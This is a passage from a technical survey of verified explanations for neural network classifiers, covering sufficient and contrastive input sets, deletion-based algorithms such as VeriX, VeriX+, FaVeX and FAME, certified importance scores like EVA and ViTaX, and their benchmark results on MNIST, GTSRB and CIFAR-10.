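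*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that, by duality, contrastive sets give the same list of relevant inputs. Removing an input from a minimal sufficient set leaves that set with no input in common with some minimal contrastive set, so the removed input must belong to that contrastive set. The same argument works in the other direction. An input is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the class, so one verifier query per input, with all the others held fixed, is enough to find every necessary input. Finding the relevant inputs is harder because an input may matter only in combination with others.

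An irrelevant input can still affect the class at other points in the ball. In the example network at (1, 0) with a radius of 0.8, the only minimal sufficient set is {x2}, so x1 is irrelevant. But when x2 is −0.8, the class depends on x1. By definition, x1 is still irrelevant because no change to it within the ball can alter the decision while x2 stays at 0, and because changing x2 alone can.

### How the answer changes with the radius

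Increasing the radius adds points to the ball and removes none, so a contrastive set stays contrastive, but a sufficient set may stop being sufficient. The minimal sets can change in more complicated ways, as an example from Huang and Marques-Silva shows. Their classifier has three real-valued inputs and returns class 1 when 0 < x1 < 2 and 4·x1 ≥ x2 + x3, and class 0 otherwise.

At (1, 1, 1) the class is 1. In the L_1 ball of radius 1, the minimal sufficient set is {x1}, because with x1 held at 1, the sum x2 + x3 can rise from 2 to at most 3, which is below 4. If the changes are unrestricted, the minimal sufficient set is {x1, x2, x3}, because an extreme enough value of any one input changes the class.

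The same classifier gives six different answers in L_∞ balls:

| L_∞ radius | Minimal contrastive sets | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/3 | none | the empty set |
| above 1/3, up to 0.4 | {x1, x2, x3} | {x1}, {x2} and {x3} |
| above 0.4, up to 0.5 | {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} | {x1} and {x2, x3} |
| above 0.5, up to 1 | {x1} | {x1} |
| above 1, up to 2 | {x1} and {x2, x3} | {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} |
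| above 2 | {x1}, {x2} and {x3} | {x1, x2, x3} |

At a radius of 0.4, holding x2 fixed is enough to guarantee the decision. At 0.45 it isn't, because lowering x1 to 0.55 and raising x3 to 1.45 gives 2.2 on one side of the inequality and 2.45 on the other. As the radius grows, the number of minimal sufficient sets goes from one to three, then to one, two and one again. At a radius of 0.6, x2 and x3 are irrelevant, though both are relevant at 0.4 and at 1.5.

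The first row in which any input matters also treats all three alike, even though a change in x1 moves the inequality four times as far as the same change in x2. A sufficient set records whether holding an input is enough, and does not measure how strongly that input affects the score. (Numerical importance scores, which a later section covers, try to measure this.)

The inputs a decision depends on are defined only once someone chooses a norm and a radius. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, suggest looking for the radii at which the minimal sufficient sets change. In one of their examples, a classifier with two inputs returns class 0 at (0, 1), and the class first changes when the first input reaches about 0.695. The minimal sufficient set is empty at a radius of 0.5, contains the first input at 0.7, and stays the same at every larger radius.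 One threshold is therefore enough to describe how the set changes for this decision, while the classifier in the table needs five.

### When the explanation is empty

If a verifier certifies the whole ball, the ball contains no counterexample, so no set is contrastive. The empty set is then sufficient, since the decision holds with nothing held fixed. It is also the only minimal sufficient set, because any other set stays sufficient when its members are removed. Izza and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, point out that the duality between sufficient and contrastive sets still holds. The empty set hits every contrastive set because there are none. Conversely, no set can share a member with the empty set, so no set is contrastive.

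An empty minimal sufficient set means that no change within the ball alters the decision, but the decision may still depend heavily on the input's values. For the margin x1 + x2 − 0.5 at (1, 1), the set is empty at a radius of 0.5. The classifier still uses both inputs, and it returns the other class at (0, 0), which lies outside the ball. A classifier that answers "3" to every picture also has an empty set, but it ignores its input. A certificate at radius 0.5 does not distinguish these two cases, but a larger radius can, because the first classifier's set stops being empty at 0.75, while the second's is empty at every radius.

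Training a network for certification makes it harder to explain, because more balls become free of counterexamples and each of those balls yields an empty explanation. The AD-CERT network for MNIST has a certified accuracy of 93.98% at an L_∞ radius of 0.3, so the minimal sufficient set at that radius is empty for at least that share of the test images. Finding which pixels matter for one of those images requires a radius large enough for some perturbation to change the decision. A much smaller radius gives a non-empty explanation for a less robust network, so comparing the two networks' explanations at the same radius would partly measure their robustness.

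At the other extreme, some inputs have a non-empty explanation at every positive radius. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that every classifier with real-valued inputs and at least two possible answers has such inputs. These inputs lie on the boundary between two classes, where an arbitrarily small change can alter the answer.

### Counterfactual dependence

In the 1970s, the philosopher David Lewis developed a similar idea, in which one event depends counterfactually on another if the first would not have happened without the second. For a classifier, this suggests changing one input and seeing whether the answer changes. Ignatiev and colleagues made this connection in a 2020 paper, describing a contrastive explanation as a counterfactual link between the outcome someone wanted and the one they got.

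Overdetermination is a well-known difficulty for the simple counterfactual test. Suppose two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. The victim would still have died if only one of them had fired, so under the test the death depends on neither shot, although the shots clearly caused it.

The same situation can arise with classifiers. The 2018 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues contains a model that takes two whole numbers and returns 1 if at least one of them is positive, and 2 otherwise. For the numbers 3 and 2 it returns 1. Changing either number alone to −5 leaves the answer at 1, so testing one input at a time would suggest that the answer depends on neither. The minimal sufficient sets are the first number alone and the second number alone, and the only minimal contrastive set contains both. The linear example has the same structure at radii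 from 0.75 to just under 1.5.

Sufficient and contrastive sets handle these cases because they concern groups of inputs. The minimal sufficient sets show that either number would have been enough, and the contrastive set shows that both must change to alter the answer. The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a similar idea in 1965: a cause is typically a necessary part of a condition that is sufficient for the effect, though other conditions could also have produced it. Each member of a minimal sufficient set fits this description because the set is not sufficient without it, and other sufficient sets may exist.

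Counterfactual dependence, however, concerns what would have happened if an input had been different, usually in one particular way. A contrastive set only requires that some change within the ball alters the class, and a verifier searches for the worst one. A pixel can therefore be necessary because one unusual value changes the class, even if every other value in the ball leaves the class unchanged.

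Overdetermination also matters when people use these sets to detect bias. La Malfa and colleagues call a decision biased if changing only protected words, such as the name of a film's director, can alter it, which means the protected words form a contrastive set. This test frees all the protected words together, so it detects cases where two of them would each have been enough. But suppose the director's name and the word "superb" would each have been enough for a positive verdict. Changing only the name then leaves the verdict the same, so the test detects no bias. Yet the name is a minimal sufficient set by itself, so keeping it fixed guarantees the verdict whatever changes the ball allows to the other words. This counts as bias if a protected word must never be able to decide the outcome, but not if it only must not have made the difference in this case.

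## Computing verified explanations

The deletion algorithm finds a minimal sufficient set of pixels for an MNIST image with 784 verifier queries, one per pixel. Checking every possible set of fixed pixels would be infeasible, because there are 2^784 of them. Most later methods are meant to reduce the number of queries, the computation each query takes, or the size of the resulting set.

### The deletion algorithm

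The algorithm starts with every input fixed and then considers the inputs one at a time:

1. Free the next input, along with all the inputs that are already free.
2. Run a verifier on the points of the ball that differ from the original only in the free inputs.
3. If the verifier proves that the decision holds, leave the new input free. If it finds a counterexample, fix the input again.

After the last input has been processed, the inputs that remain fixed form a minimal sufficient set. John Chinneck and Erik Dravnieks published the same idea in 1991 for finding contradictory constraints in linear programs. Huang and Marques-Silva adapted it to L_p balls, where each step becomes an ordinary robustness query.

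One pass over the inputs is enough. Later steps only free more inputs, so a counterexample that prevented the algorithm from freeing an input would still exist at the end, and a second attempt would fail too. Each input needs its own query, with the previously freed inputs still free, because inputs that are safe to free separately may not be safe to free together.

The order in which the algorithm tries to free the inputs can change the result. The classifier from the previous section returns class 1 when 0 < x1 < 2 and 4·x1 ≥ x2 + x3. At the input (1, 1, 1) with an L_∞ radius of 0.45, an algorithm that starts with x1 can free it, because 4·x1 falls only to 2.2 while x2 + x3 stays at 2. It can't then free x2, because x2 + x3 could rise to 2.45, and it can't free x3 for the same reason, so the result is {x2, x3}. If it starts with x2 and x3 instead, it can free both, because their sum reaches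 only 2.9 while 4·x1 stays at 4. Only x1 must then stay fixed, so the result is {x1}.

The algorithm can produce any minimal sufficient set if it tries the inputs in the right order. If it tries the inputs outside the set first, it frees all of them because the set is sufficient, and then it can't free any member of the set because the set is minimal. The algorithm can therefore find the smallest sufficient set, but choosing the order that leads to it would require already knowing the set.

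### Choosing the order

The usual approach is to free the least influential inputs first. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) estimates influence by setting each pixel to zero, or inverting its brightness, and measuring how much the predicted class's score falls. On MNIST with a radius of 0.05, this order left an average of 181 pixels fixed, compared with 294 for a random order. On GTSRB, a collection of traffic sign photographs, with a radius of 0.005, the averages were 357 and 384.

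Each fixed pixel comes with a counterexample, which shows how the decision could change if that pixel were not fixed. Many of the fixed pixels in the MNIST images belong to the black background. In a picture of a 2, for example, some of them rule out a 0 or a 3, which would have white pixels there. Wu and colleagues also tested a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline, using pictures from a wing camera. For a numerical output, the decision counts as unchanged as long as the estimate stays within a chosen tolerance. The fixed pixels included an area at the bottom of the picture with no line in it, because the network also relies on the absence of the line.

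Setting a pixel to zero ignores the radius, although the explanation only concerns changes within it. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor, VeriX+. For each pixel, VeriX+ instead computes a lower bound on the predicted class's score when only that pixel varies within the radius. It puts the pixels with the highest bounds first.

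However, a fall in that score need not change the decision if the other classes' scores fall as well. De Palma and Urban's program FaVeX therefore ranks pixels by a lower bound on the margin. The table shows the average number of fixed pixels over 100 images for networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons.

| Order based on | MNIST, ε = 0.2 | GTSRB, ε = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
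| Effect of deleting or inverting the pixel (VeriX) | 94.0 | 851.6 | 310.6 |
| Bound on the predicted class's score (VeriX+) | 77.5 | 289.6 | 222.7 |
| Bound on the margin, by intervals (FaVeX) | 82.7 | 287.3 | 221.0 |
| Bound on the margin, by α-CROWN (FaVeX) | 102.4 | 287.0 | 204.2 |

Taking the radius into account had a large effect on GTSRB, where each image has 1,024 pixels. Switching from the score to the margin had a much smaller effect, and on MNIST it made the sets larger. Tighter bounds did not reliably give a better order, since α-CROWN had the worst result on MNIST.

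### Freeing several inputs with one query

VeriX+ also reduces the number of queries by testing whole groups of inputs. It splits the ordered list in half and tries to free the first half at once. If the verifier proves that this is safe, hundreds of inputs need no further queries. Otherwise VeriX+ splits that half again, and so on down to single inputs. The result is the same as with the deletion algorithm because both process the inputs in the same order.

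This binary search works best when the explanation is small. It takes at most about 30 queries if only one of 784 pixels has to stay fixed, but about 1,300 if all of them do, because nearly all the group tests fail and the program still has to test single pixels.

VeriX+ can also use QuickXplain, an algorithm Ulrich Junker published in 2004. When the first half of a group fails, QuickXplain tests the second half before splitting the first. This changes the order of the tests and can lead to a smaller explanation. On a GTSRB network with VeriX's order, QuickXplain reduced the average explanation from 529 pixels to 485. With the better order from VeriX+, the average hardly changed, from 333.6 to 333.4, while the time rose from 150 seconds to 196.

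A third change makes each query faster. VeriX+ tries to rule out the rival classes one by one, starting with the highest-scoring one, because that class is the most likely to yield a counterexample and a single counterexample ends the query. On one GTSRB network, this change alone reduced the time per image from 1,898 seconds to 1,313.

The table compares VeriX with VeriX+, which uses the new order, binary search and the ranking of rivals. The averages cover the first 100 test images, excluding those for which the whole ball was robust. The radius was 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for the other datasets.

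| Network | VeriX, pixels | VeriX, seconds | VeriX+, pixels | VeriX+, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 186.7 | 92 | 179.5 | 28 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 105.7 | 439 | 100.8 | 42 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 529.4 | 615 | 333.6 | 150 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 569.0 | 1,898 | 355.8 | 251 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 588.9 | 438 | 465.8 | 239 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 664.8 | 1,617 | 553.5 | 371 |

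All six networks are tiny, with only 20 ReLUs each.

### Starting with a simplified network

Another way to reduce the computation each query takes is to run it on a smaller network. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) merge neurons that behave alike within the ball, and widen the smaller network's output into a range that covers the error from merging. Any set that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

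A counterexample for the smaller network may not be one for the original, so the program runs it on the original network. If the original also changes its answer, the input being tested has to stay fixed. If it doesn't, the program splits some of the merged neurons again and repeats the query.

A toy network in the paper has three inputs between 0 and 1. At (0, 1, 1) it predicts class 2, with a score of 46 against 15 for class 1. Fixing the third input at 1 is sufficient if the network still predicts class 2 for all values of the other two. With all three hidden neurons merged, the score lies between 4 and 28 for class 1 and between 17 and 59 for class 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that the third input is sufficient. With only two neurons merged, the ranges shrink to 8–22 and 37–55, which no longer overlap and therefore prove it.

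On 100 images per dataset, this method reduced the average time from 208 seconds to 122 on MNIST, from 1,838 to 1,181 on CIFAR-10, and from 23,504 to 10,235 on GTSRB. The deletion algorithm can stop at any point and still return a sufficient set, because the inputs it has not reached stay fixed. The new method also gives a smaller set when the algorithm stops early. After 100 seconds per MNIST image, 409 pixels were still fixed with the original network and 204 with the new method.

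Bassan and colleagues also checked sets from Anchors, the sampling method from the previous section. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but only 25% of its sets were sufficient on MNIST, 17% on GTSRB and 3% on CIFAR-10.

### What a timeout does to an explanation

The deletion algorithm finds a minimal set only if every query ends with a proof or a counterexample. If a query times out, the algorithm has to keep the input fixed, because freeing it without a proof could make the set insufficient.

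The verifier has proved that the decision holds while the free inputs vary together, as long as the fixed inputs keep their values. An input may be fixed because changing it can alter the decision, or only because the verifier failed to settle whether it can.

The explanation therefore depends partly on the verifier. When Wu and colleagues replaced VeriX's complete verifier with DeepPoly, which computes linear bounds without search, the average MNIST explanation grew from 181 pixels to 331. These larger sets are all still sufficient, but many of their pixels are included because the bounds were loose, not because the network relies on them.

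On larger networks, the problem can affect the whole explanation. De Palma and Urban ran the standard algorithm on CNN-7, a network trained for certification, with about 230,000 ReLUs. They used MNIST images, a radius of 0.25 and a limit of 60 seconds per query. After four hours per image, the algorithm had fixed an average of 452 pixels, but the verifier had not found a counterexample for any of them, so as far as that run shows, possibly none of them were needed.

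If the verifier times out on an input, the method leaves that input free and labels it unknown. Later queries therefore cover a larger set of changes, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The method sorts the inputs into three groups: invariant inputs, for which the verifier returned a proof; counterfactual inputs, for which it found a counterexample; and unknown inputs. The explanation consists of the counterfactual and unknown inputs.

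The paper illustrates this with a small nine-input network trained on breast cancer data, using a radius of 0.6. The table shows both methods going through the inputs in order.

| Input tested | Standard method: already free | Result | New method: already free | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to x5, in turn | the inputs before it | proof | the inputs before it | proof |
| x6 | x1–x5 | counterexample | x1–x5 | counterexample |
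| x7 | x1–x5 | timeout | x1–x5 | timeout |
| x8 | x1–x5 | proof | x1–x5, x7 | counterexample |
| x9 | x1–x5, x8 | timeout | x1–x5, x7 | counterexample |

The standard method returns {x6, x7, x9}, with a counterexample only for x6. The new method returns {x6, x7, x8, x9} and labels x7 as unknown and x6, x8 and x9 as counterfactual.

De Palma and Urban treat the counterfactual inputs as more important and x7 as less important, but the steps in the table do not support this ranking. The decision provably holds with x1 to x5 and x8 free, so any counterexample for x8 must also change x7. So x7 belongs to some minimal contrastive set and, by duality, to some minimal sufficient set, which makes it provably relevant. There is no such proof for x8. The query for x7 timed out, so there may be a counterexample that changes x7 but not x8.

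The same uncertainty affects counterfactual inputs in general. In the standard method, a counterexample proves that the new input matters because the verifier has already proved that the decision holds while that input stays fixed. The new method lacks this proof once an unknown input is free.

The new set is also not minimal, since the standard run proved that {x6, x7, x9} is sufficient without x8. This conflicts with the paper's definition, which requires that the verifier cannot prove robustness when any one input is moved from the explanation to the invariant inputs.

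Even so, the new method finds many real counterexamples where the standard one finds none. CNN-3 in the table is a smaller network with about 24,600 ReLUs. The figures are averages over 10 images for CNN-3 and 3 for CNN-7.

| Network, dataset, radius | Standard: pixels fixed | With a counterexample | Seconds | New: counterfactual | Unknown | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST, 0.25 | 247.8 | 0 | 2,690 | 160.3 | 94.4 | 613 |
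| CNN-3, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 461.0 | 0 | 8,984 | 210.4 | 251.7 | 1,151 |
| CNN-7, MNIST, 0.25 | 452.0 | 0 | 14,318 | 207.3 | 249.3 | 4,447 |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 730.7 | 0 | 25,487 | 467.0 | 266.3 | 6,533 |

The new explanations are less than 3% larger in total. On one MNIST image, the counterfactual pixels formed a small group that suggested a recognizable change to another digit, while the standard explanation covered much of the picture.

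### Reusing work from earlier queries

Consecutive queries in the deletion algorithm are almost identical, because each one usually frees one more input. FaVeX takes advantage of this in two ways.

First, FaVeX reuses proofs. A branch-and-bound proof ends with a list of cases, each defined by the signs of certain ReLUs, and FaVeX starts the next query from this list instead of from the whole ball. This is sound because the cases still cover every possible input. In the nine-input example, the standard method's proof for x8 split on two ReLUs and ended with three cases, so the query for x9 starts with those three.

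The second speeds up the search for counterexamples. A failed attack still ends at a point where the margin is small. FaVeX starts the next attack from that point and changes only the newly freed input, which leaves much less to search.

FaVeX also combines binary search with individual tests. It starts by testing groups of inputs and switches to testing one at a time once an input fails on its own, because large groups of free inputs are rare after that.

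De Palma and Urban timed each step on the GTSRB network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, at a radius of 0.1. Testing one input at a time took an average of 688 seconds per image, and binary search took 477. Reusing the cases cut the average to 275 seconds, adding the restricted attack cut it to 55, and then switching to single tests cut it to 30. The explanations averaged about 287 pixels at every step.

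On the convolutional networks, reusing cases did not help, probably because with so many ReLUs, a split that is useful for one query is rarely useful for the next. Binary search was often slower than testing one input at a time, as expected with such large explanations. The restricted attack still helped on MNIST. On CNN-3 it raised the average number of counterfactual pixels from 135 to 158, so whether a pixel counts as counterfactual or unknown depends partly on the strength of the attack.

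### Freeing many inputs with one linear bound

All of these methods need an order in which to process the inputs. Boumazouza and colleagues object that this is circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which inputs matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to show. Their program, FAME, uses the terms of a linear bound to choose which inputs to free.

CROWN gives one such bound on the margin for each rival class. For a group of pixels, the program adds up the most that each pixel's term can lower the bound. If the total is no greater than the bound's value at the original input for every rival, the program can free the whole group at once. This is safe because the total accounts for all the pixels changing at the same time.

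Finding the largest such group is a knapsack problem, in which one tries to pack as many items as possible without exceeding a limit. With two classes there is one budget, and taking the cheapest pixels first gives the best answer. With more classes, every pixel has a separate cost for each rival and the problem is NP-hard. FAME uses a shortcut, repeatedly choosing the pixel whose largest share of any budget is smallest. An example from the paper has budgets of 10 and 20:

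| Pixel | Cost against class 1 (budget 10) | Cost against class 2 (budget 20) | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| j1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| j2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| j3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

The shortcut frees j3 first and then j1, which together use 5 units of the first budget and 11 of the second. Adding j2 would bring the first total to 12, so j2 stays fixed. In tests with a single round of freeing, the shortcut was about ten times as fast as an exact solver and left at most nine more pixels fixed on average.

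A linear bound computed for the whole ball is often too loose to leave any budget, so FAME computes it for a smaller region in which at most m pixels vary, and frees at most m of them. It tries different values of m, keeps the largest group it finds, and recomputes the bound with those pixels free. When it can't free any more groups, it tests the remaining pixels one by one. The result is minimal only in the sense that FAME cannot free another pixel using CROWN's bounds. To get a truly minimal set, FAME can pass the remaining pixels to VeriX+ and its exact verifier.

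Boumazouza and colleagues compared the methods on four of the VeriX+ networks, with the same radii as before. They again used 100 images per dataset and left out the robust ones.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
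| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

FAME alone was faster on all four networks and gave smaller sets on three. But the reduction in size is uncertain, because the VeriX+ results here differ from those in the VeriX+ paper. For the fully connected MNIST network, that paper reports an average of 180 pixels, smaller than any figure in the first row.

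FAME also produced explanations for a small residual network on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, where VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. A single round freed about 5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds freed an average of 476 and took about 32 minutes per image. The paper reports a lower average, 241 free pixels, for the complete program, which includes the final single-pixel tests. Since those tests can only increase the number of free pixels, the two averages may come from different groups of images.

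Another approach is to train a network to output a sufficient set along with its answer, which would avoid the long series of queries. Boumazouza and colleagues cite 2025 work by Shahaf Bassan, Ron Eliav and Shlomit Gur on such self-explaining networks. Proving that the set is sufficient would still take one verifier query.

### Explanation size as a sign of error

Explanations tend to be larger when the network is wrong. On the fully connected MNIST network, Wu and colleagues found that VeriX+ fixed an average of 177 pixels for correctly classified images and 399 for misclassified ones. They took 300 images of each kind and left out those with a robust ball. After adversarial training, the averages were 128 and 311.

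They then tried to detect the network's errors from explanation size and the network's confidence in its answer. They trained a simple classifier on 700 images and tested it on 300 others, drawn from a collection in which the network had misclassified half the images. The classifier was right 82% of the time on MNIST and 73% on GTSRB, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Explanation size also helped detect unfamiliar inputs. Wu and colleagues converted 300 CIFAR-10 photographs and 300 traffic signs to small greyscale pictures and ran the convolutional MNIST network on them. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random unfamiliar picture above a random familiar one. The AUROC for explanation size was 93% on the photographs and 98% on the traffic signs, higher than for the network's confidence.

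A small margin is probably part of the reason, because changes to a few pixels are enough to eliminate it, so more pixels have to stay fixed. A small margin is itself a warning sign, and computing it takes only one run of the network, while VeriX+ took an average of 42 seconds to compute an explanation on the convolutional MNIST network. The comparison with confidence suggests that explanation size adds some information, but Wu and colleagues did not compare explanation size with a certified radius, which also measures how close an input is to a change of class.

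These tests also used networks small enough for an exact verifier. On a network like CNN-7, where the standard method found no counterexamples, an explanation may be large only because the verifier ran out of time.

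## Certified importance scores

The explanations in the previous section sort pixels into fixed and free, and treat all the fixed ones alike. Importance scores instead give each input a number, and usually appear as a heat map over the image. The popular methods for computing them give no guarantees over a perturbation ball. Newer methods do, but not all their guarantees concern the decision.

### What gradient and sampling scores measure

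A saliency map scores each pixel by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that pixel changes by a tiny amount. At (1, 0), the gradient of the example network's margin is (0, 2), so x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 2. At (0.4, −0.6), the gradient is (−1, 1), which makes the two inputs equally important. A gradient describes the network only very close to one point.

LIME tests a wider range of changes to the picture. It switches segments on and off at random, records the network's output each time, and fits a simple model to the results. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* that a picture with 64 segments has more than 10^19 combinations. LIME can therefore try only a tiny fraction of them.

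SHAP uses a formula from game theory. To score an input, it keeps some set of the other inputs at their actual values and fills in the rest from reference examples. It then measures how much the average output changes when the input being scored also takes its actual value. The SHAP value is a weighted average of this change over all possible sets. With n inputs there are 2^(n−1) sets, so most programs estimate the average from a sample of them.

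*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimate with proven bounds. Its algorithm splits the sets into those that contain a given input and those that don't, then uses bound propagation to bound the change in each group. After one split, each group has half the total weight. If the change lies between 0.2 and 0.6 in one group and between 0 and 0.2 in the other, the SHAP value lies between 0.1 and 0.4. Further splits narrow this range until it reaches the exact value, though this can take exponential time.

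Even an exact SHAP value does not show whether changing an input can change the decision. Suppose the example network is evaluated at (1, 0), with (1, −0.8) and (1, 0.8) as the reference examples. Their margins are −0.1 and 3.1, which average 1.5, the same as the margin at (1, 0). The SHAP values of x1 and x2 are therefore both zero, but changing only x2, from 0 to −0.8, changes the class.

### A stable decision or a stable explanation

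A sufficient set guarantees that the decision stays the same when certain inputs vary. This is easy to confuse with a guarantee that the explanation stays the same when the input varies.

Robustness of the decision and stability of the explanation do not imply each other. The example network provably returns class A everywhere in the L_∞ ball of radius 0.6 around (1, 0), but at (0.4, −0.6), which is in the ball, the gradient gives different scores than at (1, 0). A method that highlights the top left corner of every picture gives a perfectly stable explanation, whatever the network does.

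### EVA: how much fixing a region helps

Fel and colleagues introduced EVA, which scores regions of an image by their importance to the decision. The adversarial overlap is the largest amount by which a rival class's score can exceed the predicted class's score anywhere in the ball. It equals the smallest margin with its sign reversed. EVA computes an upper bound on the overlap with every pixel free to vary, then another with one region fixed. The region's score is the difference between the two bounds.

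In the example at ε = 0.8, the true overlap is 0.1. Fixing x2 lowers it to −1.5, while fixing x1 leaves it at 0.1. With exact overlaps, x2 would therefore score 1.6 and x1 would score 0.

The published formula bounds the two class scores separately, which loses information. Over the whole ball, class A scores at least 1.5 and class B at most 2.6, so the bound on the overlap is 1.1. With either input fixed, class A scores at least 1.7 and class B at most 1.8, so the bound is 0.1. Each input's importance score is the difference between these bounds, 1.0. All three bounds are valid, but the difference between two upper bounds can be larger or smaller than the true difference, so EVA certifies neither the importance scores nor their ranking.

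EVA can still prove that a region is a sufficient set if the bound with that region fixed is below zero, because then no counterexample remains. This almost certainly did not happen in the MNIST tests, which scored the cells of a 12-by-12 grid at an L_∞ radius of 0.5. At that radius every pixel can turn mid-grey, so the balls around all the digits contain the same uniformly grey image. Fixing one cell still lets the other 143 turn grey.

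Fel and colleagues compared EVA with ten other methods, including Greedy-AS, which builds its ranking from adversarial attacks and can need more than 50,000 of them per explanation. The table uses four common measures. Deletion replaces the most important regions first and tracks how fast the class's probability falls. Insertion starts with the regions replaced, restores the most important first, and tracks how fast the probability rises. Fidelity is the correlation between the scores of a group of regions and the effect of replacing them. Robustness-Sr measures the smallest change to the highest-scoring regions that alters the class. The times are for 500 images, or 100 for ImageNet.

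| Dataset | Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Fidelity (higher is better) | Robustness-Sr (lower is better) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Saliency | 0.193 | 0.633 | 0.378 | 0.071 | 0.04 |
| MNIST | Greedy-AS | 0.260 | 0.497 | 0.110 | 0.061 | 335 |
| MNIST | EVA | 0.089 | 0.736 | 0.428 | 0.069 | 1.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | Saliency | 0.171 | 0.172 | −0.021 | 0.026 | 0.16 |
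| CIFAR-10 | Greedy-AS | 0.205 | 0.264 | −0.003 | 0.013 | 4,618 |
| CIFAR-10 | EVA | 0.164 | 0.290 | 0.352 | 0.025 | 12.7 |
| ImageNet | Greedy-AS | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.023 | 0.612 | 180,056 |
| ImageNet | EVA, hybrid version | 0.070 | 0.289 | 0.048 | 0.758 | 6,454 |

EVA was about 260 times as fast as Greedy-AS on MNIST and scored better on every measure except Robustness-Sr. Fel and colleagues consider that measure biased towards Greedy-AS because both use the same attack. The verified bounds do not explain all of EVA's success, because a version that sampled random points instead had slightly better fidelity (0.397) and Robustness-Sr (0.022) on CIFAR-10, though it took 15 times as long.

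Fel and colleagues also report that tighter bounds give better explanations. On MNIST, the tightest combination of methods they tried had the best results, with a fidelity of 0.428 against 0.222 for plain intervals. But another method with much tighter bounds than intervals did slightly worse than intervals on all four measures.

The ImageNet version has no theoretical guarantee, as Fel and colleagues state. It estimates the range of values in a late layer from random samples and computes bounds only from there to the output. Sampling can miss extreme values, so the final bounds may be wrong.

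### Does EVA keep the sufficiency guarantee?

Boumazouza and colleagues, including EVA co-author Melanie Ducoffe, object that hybrids of formal and statistical methods such as EVA "often fail to preserve the mathematical properties of the explanation". Thomas Fel, EVA's first author, presents the method again as a source of strong formal guarantees in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which predates the objection.

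Fel and the critics mean different things by "guarantee". Fel means that the bounds cover every perturbation in the ball, which is true of the original version of EVA. The critics want a set of features that provably preserves the decision, and ranking features by their EVA scores does not provide one.

An input can be necessary to a decision and still get an EVA score of zero. Suppose the margin is the smaller of x1 and x2, and the input is (1, 1) with an L_∞ radius of 1.2. Lowering either input alone to −0.2 changes the class, so both are necessary. But if one is fixed, the other can still change the class, so the overlap stays at 0.2 and each input gets an EVA score of exactly zero, even with perfect bounds. Fel and colleagues prove that EVA ranks inputs well by the Robustness-Sr measure, but their proof assumes exact overlaps and a single nearest counterexample, and this case has two.

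A user can restore the guarantee by fixing the highest-scoring regions together and using a verifier to check whether the decision holds. EVA then only sets the order of the regions, like the rankings in the previous section.

### One chosen wrong class

Misreading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit is far more dangerous than misreading it as "no passing", even if the network is closer to making the second mistake. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents ViTaX, a program that certifies a decision against one wrong class that the user chooses.

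ViTaX ranks the pixels by the gradient of the chosen class's score. It then uses binary search to find how many of the top-ranked pixels can vary together, with the rest fixed, while the verifier can still prove that the predicted class outscores the chosen one. This takes about ten queries for an MNIST image. The result can guarantee, for example, that a stop sign will not be classified as a 60 km/h sign even if these pixels change by up to ε, though it could still be classified as some third class.

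ViTaX displays the pixels that vary in its proof, while VeriX displays the ones that stay fixed, so the published comparison of their sizes is misleading. On MNIST, ViTaX displayed an average of 121 pixels and took 12 seconds, while VeriX displayed 472 and took 700 seconds. Wang and colleagues treat the smaller set as the better explanation. But ViTaX proved only that varying its 121 sensitive pixels cannot change the prediction to one particular class, while VeriX's result lets 312 pixels vary without changing the prediction to any other class.

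ViTaX scores better on set size, where smaller is better, when it uses a weaker verifier. On a small MNIST network, the exact solver gave sets of 130 pixels and an approximate one gave 111. Wang and colleagues suggest that the approximation forces the search towards more critical pixels. A simpler explanation is that the approximate solver proves less, so fewer pixels qualify.

The displayed pixels are not a sufficient set either. Wang and colleagues held these pixels fixed and replaced the others with values from images of the chosen class. The network avoided the chosen class in 97% of trials on MNIST but only 70% on traffic signs. For larger networks, with up to about 694,000 parameters, ViTaX uses a probabilistic solver called CP-Star, so those guarantees are statistical.

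### Sets that are sufficient most of the time

Exact sufficient sets, like the ones with hundreds of pixels in the previous section, are often too large to be useful to a person. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) cites the psychologist George Miller's 1956 work for the view that people struggle with more than nine features.

A probabilistic sufficient set is smaller because it tolerates exceptions. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines it as a set S for which

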